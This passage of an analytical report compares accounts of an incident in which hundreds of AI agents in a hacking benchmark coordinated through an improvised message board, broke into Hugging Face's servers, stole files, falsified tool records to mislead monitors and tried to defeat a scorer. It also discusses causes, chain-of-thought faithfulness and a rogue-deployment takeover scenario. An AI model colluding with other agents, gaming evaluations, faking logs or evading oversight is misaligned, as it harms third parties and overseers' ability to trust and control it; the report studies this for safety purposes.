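The accounts differ partly because their scopes differ. OpenAI was describing a habit it had traced back to May, when agents really were searching for missing files. It also organised its account around how agents gained access to each system. It says the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure, such as the attempt to replace target programs, did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise. This may well be right about access, because modifying a program in Artifactory's cache does not give agents access to Hugging Face. The investigators looked instead at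 why the agents acted, and by that measure both attacks were part of one effort to get past the scorer.

The stolen files do little to show which of the two motives the agents had. The agents copied a 731-megabyte private file and a smaller archive from the related benchmark CyberGym. An agent looking for solutions would want these files, but so would one hoping to learn how earlier runs were scored.

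But the reports still contradict each other on which motive came first, and the independent investigators have the better evidence. They had AI agents tag the stated reasons in 100 transcripts, a method with the weaknesses already described, while OpenAI gives no count and quotes no reasoning. The order matters to anyone designing a test, because keeping solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that already had the answers, whereas telling them truthfully how the scorer worked might have. OpenAI probably knew about the disagreement, since it had commented on the investigators' draft six days before publication. It may have thought the distinction unimportant because the agents were trying to cheat either way.

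### Whether false records reached OpenAI's monitors

The reports also conflict over the falsified transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received. OpenAI may also have meant only that no agent managed to erase its past actions, which is what the investigators found for the period up to July 13. Or OpenAI may not have observed the 96 cases itself, although it had read a draft that described them. However, an invented result in a log would ordinarily count as an effect on the log.

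This matters because OpenAI's plan depends heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and tool actions. If those monitors read the same records as the investigators, an agent can show them a harmless command while it runs another. The agents' reasoning would probably still have exposed them in July. OpenAI could clear this up by saying whether its monitors read those records.

### Hugging Face's account

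Hugging Face is a valuable third source because it began its investigation as the victim of an unknown attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its detection system, which uses AI to sort security signals, flagged the compromise. The company then ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already concluded that an autonomous AI agent system drove the attack from end to end.

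The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, by OpenAI's account, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the same credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. The two companies had thus traced the same attack from opposite ends using separate records, which is better confirmation than any agreement between the two August reports.

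Hugging Face later published a detailed technical timeline. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates it to July 27, and Willison (2026) linked to it on July 28, so Forlini's date of July 29 appears slightly late. According to the figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions spanning 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

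Most of this came from logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox. Hugging Face matched these logs against its own server records and deciphered most of the agents' encrypted code with open-weight models, in particular GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Unlike OpenAI's investigators, it therefore did not depend on a model that had taken part in the attack, although GLM-5.2 can also make mistakes.

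The 17,600 actions include preparation on other people's systems as well as attacks on Hugging Face's servers, since the first action took place two days before agents extracted any files from those servers. If about 700 agents took part, they averaged only about 25 actions each, which is very few for agents that could run for days. Hugging Face probably recovered only part of what they did, and many of them may have worked in places that left no record in these logs.

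Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, was struck that every destructive command sent to the cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He thought the agent was being somewhat cautious. This fits the transcript in which an agent decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. But a dry run is also a convenient way to test what a stolen credential permits, so the agents may have used dry runs without any concern for Hugging Face.

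Carreira and the timeline both refer to "the agent" in the singular. Server logs can show which credential was used to run a command, but hundreds of agents were sharing credentials and relays, so Hugging Face would have had great difficulty telling them apart. Only the transcripts and the message board could show how many agents there were.

The timeline is also less independent than the first disclosure because, according to Fortune, OpenAI contributed to it. Hugging Face has its own interests too, since a company whose defences failed looks better if the attacker was exceptionally capable.

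### Incidents known mainly from companies

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had carried out the break-ins METR later began to investigate. Meta's and Google's models were also involved in incidents during tests by Irregular, a contractor. The public knows of these cases mainly through the companies. Wijk and colleagues mention only in passing that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

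OpenAI's report gives some idea of how far to trust a company's account when there is no outside report to compare it with. OpenAI gave detailed information about dates and damage and was frank about the missed alert. It was weaker on how many agents took part and why. A company can most easily leave those points vague because outsiders cannot see the transcripts. The same caution seems sensible for the reports from Anthropic, Meta and Google. The victims of a break-in can often confirm what a model did to them, but they usually cannot check the company's explanation of why the model did it.

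### Questions to ask of two reports on the same incident

Wijk and colleagues say that agents first extracted files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on July 11 and first ran their own commands on one at around 16:00. OpenAI gives 04:38 and 16:07. This close match seems to strongly support the times that the investigators had to reconstruct, but the support is weaker if they had seen OpenAI's earlier timeline before settling on those times.

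OpenAI says the first write to the new message board was at 16:01 on July 8, seven hours before the investigators say the first message was posted. The agent that started the board had discovered that it could create folders about seven hours before it asked for help. It seems, then, that OpenAI dated a test folder and the investigators dated the first folder meant for someone to read.

The companies' reports also make claims that no outsider has tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But staff got an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, so an earlier alert might not have led them to stop it sooner. A more convincing change is that responders must now pause a run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

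OpenAI also says that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. It names ChatGPT as the product in one passage and Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary, and "can" may mean that the figure is the best of several results. Until someone outside OpenAI repeats the test, the figure is stronger evidence that instructions help than that they help this much.

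Before OpenAI published its report, 15 state attorneys general had written to demand more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. A company in that position has little reason to invent a decision as damaging as the one on June 27, so OpenAI's admission of it is probably reliable. Its reassurances need more checking, and the subpoena might help if it brings out material missing from the report, such as the prompt.

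## Competing explanations of the behaviour

OpenAI and the outside investigators mostly agree on what the agents did in July, but nobody has established why. METR and Redwood had agreed not to study how OpenAI trained the models. Only OpenAI studied that, and it reported the results in a chapter on lessons for alignment.

There are four main explanations. The test may have been faulty, training may have rewarded this kind of behaviour, or the agents may have taken one another's messages as orders. The agents may also have had a general tendency to chase scores and help other agents, even when they knew they were breaking the rules. All four could be partly true, but each calls for a different remedy. Repairing ExploitGym, for example, would do little to change a habit the models had learned in training.

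OpenAI favours the explanation that the behaviour came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages that led other models away from their goal.

### A faulty test

Agents with solvable tasks mostly stayed off the message board, as would be expected if the test was the main cause of the behaviour. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

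According to Wijk and colleagues, stuck agents ended up in the package repository, Artifactory, because their targets were existing software. The agents often thought of downloading a different version of the software or looking online for instructions on how to exploit it. Artifactory was the obvious place to try, and they found the other agents there.

Large reasoning budgets also contributed. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining the board, and then the attack, could rise with the amount of reasoning it was allowed. Some of this is unsurprising, because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across the board. Agents with solvable tasks also tend to finish and stop, so the factor of 47 reflects both how hard a task was and how long agents spent on it.

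Being stuck did not make cheating inevitable. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from this group, nearly three-quarters of the group would never have joined the board. Many of these agents may have had small budgets.

A faulty test explains why agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they chose ways they knew were forbidden. An agent can instead stop and report that a task is impossible. In AISI's July test on the live internet, some agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

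It would also be hard to remove every impossible task. The spreadsheet exercise that started the trouble in May was ordinary office work, but some of the files couldn't be reached. OpenAI says it tries to fix such faults, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Customers' tasks will have missing files and broken links too.

### Training

If training caused the behaviour, the behaviour should have first appeared during training and become more common as training rewarded it. OpenAI says this happened.

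The internal research model is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. During that training, agents could use Artifactory as a message board and to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues understand that the model was not "helpful-only", meaning one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

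After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and test runs. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the code into its answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had far more permissions than it needed, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

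OpenAI says cheating of this kind increased over the training runs that led to the incident. Most of it was milder, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI adds that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

Cooperation seems to have developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a job to a few helper agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents also learned to communicate without the tool. One would leave a note in shared storage, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and realise that other agents were there. OpenAI gives an invented but typical example in which an agent puts its answer to one test question into a web address and asks for the answer to another question.

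In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the models had learned from using the official tool that cooperation helps, and then cooperated where they were not supposed to.

This is the best available evidence about causes, but all of it comes from OpenAI. The chart of communication covers a single training run, and the chart of forbidden probing covers only part of one. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it may break into more places partly because it is more able to, not only because it has learned that doing so earns reward.

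The internal model's 95% share of the July activity is weaker evidence about its training than it seems, because neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents with the internal model as with the other, the two models could have been equally likely to take part.

This kind of cooperation can also arise without OpenAI's particular training runs. In AISI's July test, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 left public messages offering to work with other agents. Anthropic may reward similar habits in training, but then the problem would be how companies train agents in general.

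The July transcripts cannot show whether the behaviour was learned in training or was new. PHASEONE10841 wrote about using folder names to contact other agents as if the idea had just occurred to it. However, a model does not normally remember individual training exercises, but it keeps the tendencies they produce. An idea that looks new in a transcript may therefore be a trained habit.

### Messages taken as instructions

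The message board was full of requests and assignments from other agents. Wijk and colleagues say agents may have taken these as instructions, and language models learn to follow written instructions. If so, agents should have behaved differently after reading a request or assignment, whoever sent it.

Some agents clearly did, such as the one that resumed its attack on Hugging Face when another posted GO. A different agent had found credentials for a cloud service. According to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, it noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face, so it seems to have concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It was treating the board, which was only a group of other agents, as the authority on what was allowed.

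The agents that started the board had no messages to obey. PHASEONE10841 was already looking for a way to cheat when it created the first folder, and most of the agents that joined later had also gone into Artifactory looking for help or a way around their task. OpenAI's description of messages leading models away from their goal is therefore partly wrong about the order of events, because many agents had stopped using permitted methods before they read any messages.

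Agents also followed orders selectively. Some ignored a HOLD order when it was inconvenient, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the motive count gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. Obedience is probably a better explanation of how the behaviour spread and why agents with doubts continued than of how it began.

OpenAI seems to take this explanation seriously, since its plan includes training agents to resist manipulation through channels where they cannot verify the sender. That training could have stopped the agent that trusted GO, but it would not have stopped PHASEONE10841.

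### A general disposition

The agents may have been inclined to seek a passing score and to help one another, regardless of the rules. If so, the same behaviour should appear in other tests, in other companies' models, and when tasks are solvable and nobody is giving orders.

AISI found cheating in every model it checked, and OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current leading language models. In July, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued.

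There is less evidence about why agents helped each other. One agent in July asked itself whether another's success would improve its own score, and decided to help anyway because it would be altruistic and it had plenty of budget. Another did some work because it was intellectually valuable and might be useful to a peer. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents preferred projects that would help with their own tasks, and that most of those that volunteered for dangerous experiments believed they had little left to lose.

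Attacks on infrastructure fell sharply in OpenAI's experiments with the instructions and software of its public products. This is evidence against a strong, fixed disposition to cheat, although a tendency that depends on the set-up may still be dangerous. Agents also kept to some limits of their own, such as not emailing a dataset's owner.

Saying that agents cheat because they are disposed to cheat explains nothing unless it predicts how they will behave in new situations. The disposition must also have a cause, and training is the obvious candidate.

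The most plausible explanation is that training had rewarded persistence, shortcuts and improvised cooperation, and a test full of impossible tasks gave hundreds of agents a reason to use all three at once. Messages then drew in agents that might otherwise have stopped. How much each factor contributed is unknown.

### Which of OpenAI's claims outsiders have tested

Outsiders have checked the general claims in OpenAI's chapter better than the specific ones:

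| OpenAI's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking is common to leading models | AISI found cheating in all five models it checked, from two companies |
| Impossible tasks pushed agents towards the board | Wijk and colleagues reached the same conclusion from transcripts |
| Training rewarded cheating and improvised messages | None from the investigation, which excluded training |
| Communication between agents is not inherently a problem | The investigators saw agents help and harm one another, but had no comparison without a board |
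| Production safeguards would have flagged the conduct | Wijk and colleagues think filters would probably have blocked many actions, but did not test this |

The claim about communication is reasonable but incomplete. A large job often needs several agents, and they cannot divide it without exchanging information. But a model trained to benefit from cooperation may use a folder in a package repository as readily as the official tool.

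The claim about safeguards covers two systems besides the instructions. One is the filter that keeps dangerous hacking requests from reaching OpenAI's public models. OpenAI says this filter would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe, which is probably true. But ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the filter would also have flagged the work the agents were assigned. Flagging both would not show that the filter can distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

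The other system, called auto-review, is more relevant. A second model checks any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not report the number of runs or the false alarm rate, and without the false alarm rate it is hard to know whether customers would leave the system on.

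These safeguards are evidence that OpenAI's customers were at less risk than Hugging Face, but they do not explain the behaviour, even if they work perfectly.

### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal essay published the week the report came out that she had been wrong about five things when she began. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, not 1,200 in contact with one another. She had suspected that reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled, and had believed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get answer keys. She was also surprised that agents took risks for one another and went to such lengths to falsify their transcripts.

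Her conclusion was much more alarming than anything in the joint report. Six months earlier, a typical known case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Compared with that, she wrote, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

In her scenario, agents inside an AI company would set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that keep running without the company's knowledge or control. They would then weaken the systems meant to detect them and get newer, more capable models to join them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and the development of its later models. By then, governments and armies might also depend on those models.

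Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be able to take the first step by around the end of February 2027. She accepts that the July agents were not trying hard to stay hidden, but worries that they could easily have stayed hidden if they had wanted to fool people instead of a scorer. She also worries that the next group may not leave such a clear warning.

Some readers asked how a takeover could happen so soon. One listed possible means, including robots, nuclear weapons and a biological attack, and doubted that an AI would have access to most of them in six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the rogue deployment by then, and her revised text also reads that way. Others thought the main lesson was about OpenAI's precautions, and asked why it had not run the tests on machines with no outside connection.

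The 50% figure is the weakest part of her argument. She offers it as a feeling, and nobody can measure how far editing a test file is from taking over a company. The figure also depends on the next jump being as large as the last one.

The agents' goals also seem to have been more limited than their abilities. As far as anyone has shown, the July agents were trying to pass a test, and a rogue deployment needs a goal that lasts beyond the test. But agents handed over notes before their runs ended, and a different model later used what they had left behind to regain control of Artifactory. A group of short-lived agents can therefore keep a project going even if no single agent plans to. This makes Cotra's first step more believable than if every run started from nothing.

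### The case for a less alarming reading

Other readers thought "rogue" was the wrong word. One suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that talking to one another, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

There is a good case for this view. OpenAI told the agents to hack, with the usual filters off, and many had impossible tasks. The judge was the one obvious problem left for an agent that had been built to keep trying and expected the judge to reject any other method. Nearly everything the agent did that week can be read as an attempt to deal with the judge. Its behaviour can be explained without a hidden ambition, and the investigators reported none.

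One view is that the conditions were too unusual to reveal much about ordinary use. One reader called the share of impossible tasks absurd and wanted OpenAI to retire ExploitGym immediately. Another was surprised that only agents taking ExploitGym seemed to have used the board.

That last point needs some care because OpenAI's final search covered only ExploitGym transcripts. But the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in their set, so agents on other tasks cannot have written much of the main board. This is good evidence that the test itself mattered if many of those other agents could have reached the board, but neither report gives that number.

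The incident is weak evidence that the agents had long-term goals, as sceptics argue, though the harm to Hugging Face from the break-in would have been the same whether they wanted power or a passing score. The sceptics are less convincing when they treat the conditions as a one-off, because OpenAI's agents had already built message boards in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. The agents in July also understood that Hugging Face was off limits, so an overly literal reading of their instructions does not fully explain why they broke into its servers.

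### Can the agents' reasoning reveal their motives?

Both readings depend on what the agents wrote before they acted. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to act as it did. It can be unfaithful without being a deliberate lie, just as a person may sincerely give a reason for a choice that had another cause.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but explains the answer some other way, the explanation has left out the real cause. This test requires control over the hint. The investigators controlled none of the conditions in July, so they could only compare what the agents wrote with what the agents did.

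In AISI's 2026 study of cheating, models often cheated without writing anything about it. An agent's silence about a motive is therefore weak evidence that the motive was absent. This affects both the finding that almost no agent considered alerting a human and the count of agents with ethical doubts.

The reasoning the agents wrote down is better evidence. It contained many incriminating plans, many of which they carried out. OpenAI also found that the models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. An agent trying to look innocent would be unlikely to write that it was about to fake a log.

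The agents may have been open in their reasoning because they did not expect anyone to read it. One considered falsifying evidence and wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Some reminded themselves not to look at the computed flag, but they did this to control what would appear in the transcript and did not disguise their thoughts.

An agent's stated motives are most convincing when they predict what it does next. For example, PHASEONE[big] seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after its helpers failed to find the link it wanted to the ExploitGym targets, though its run may simply have ended. The investigators also think the attack faded partly because it produced no useful information about the scorer, but a large share of the agents had stopped running by then.

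Altruism is harder to judge because these models learned to write from people, and people on a team talk about fairness, promises and sacrifice. KAM1196A wrote about its "gut" before it agreed to give up its target. That may describe something that influenced the decision, or it may be how people usually write about such decisions. It is safer to conclude only that appeals to the group were often followed by help for the group.

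This evidence could easily become less reliable. OpenAI plans to monitor reasoning in training and to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. If a company penalises a model for writing about cheating but still rewards it for passing, the model earns the most reward by cheating without writing about it. OpenAI has said that it tries to avoid training on chains of thought, but it does not specify in its plan whether the new reward models will have access to them.

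### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Transcripts show what happened under one set of conditions. To find the cause, somebody has to change one condition at a time and run the agents again:

| Change | What a large fall in cheating would suggest | Reported by OpenAI or the investigators? |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tasks with a known working solution | Impossible tasks were the main trigger | No |
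| Let agents report a faulty task and get credit for it | Agents cheated because nothing else could score | No |
| Train the same model without exercises in collaboration | Training produced the cooperation | No |
| Remove the orders from an otherwise identical message board | Agents were treating messages as instructions | No |
| Tell agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag | Agents attacked Hugging Face to get past the scorer | No |
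| Use a public product's instructions and software | The behaviour depends heavily on the set-up | Yes, by OpenAI, in preliminary experiments |

OpenAI's experiment changed both the instructions to stay within bounds and the software around the model, so the fall in attacks might come from either or both. If OpenAI kept the same tasks, the experiment does show that impossible tasks alone are not enough to cause attacks at the original rate. AISI's work with GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since clearer limits reduced the model's opportunities for excuses but did not stop every attack.

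One of the cheapest and most informative experiments would give agents a way to report faulty tasks. ExploitGym already includes some vulnerabilities that people have exploited before, so researchers could mix those with tasks they had deliberately made impossible. An agent would get credit for either exploiting the vulnerability properly or correctly reporting that the task was faulty. If agents still broke out of the sandbox when an honest report would have earned the same score, faulty tests would be a much weaker explanation for the behaviour.

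The message experiment needs a different design. Agents on a shared board influence one another, so 1,000 agents on one board are closer to a single observation than to 1,000 independent ones. Researchers could instead give each agent its own board with prepared messages, some boards containing only information and others the same information plus orders. If about 25% of stuck agents normally joined an attack, roughly 150 runs with each kind of board would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. If only 10% normally joined, the same chance would require about 430 runs with each kind.

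Outsiders could run some of these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI again switched off its filters. To run them on the internal research model, which OpenAI has locked away, the company would have to bring it back under much tighter containment, and that carries some risk. Training a similar model without the collaboration exercises would avoid bringing back the original, but it would cost far more and only OpenAI could do it.
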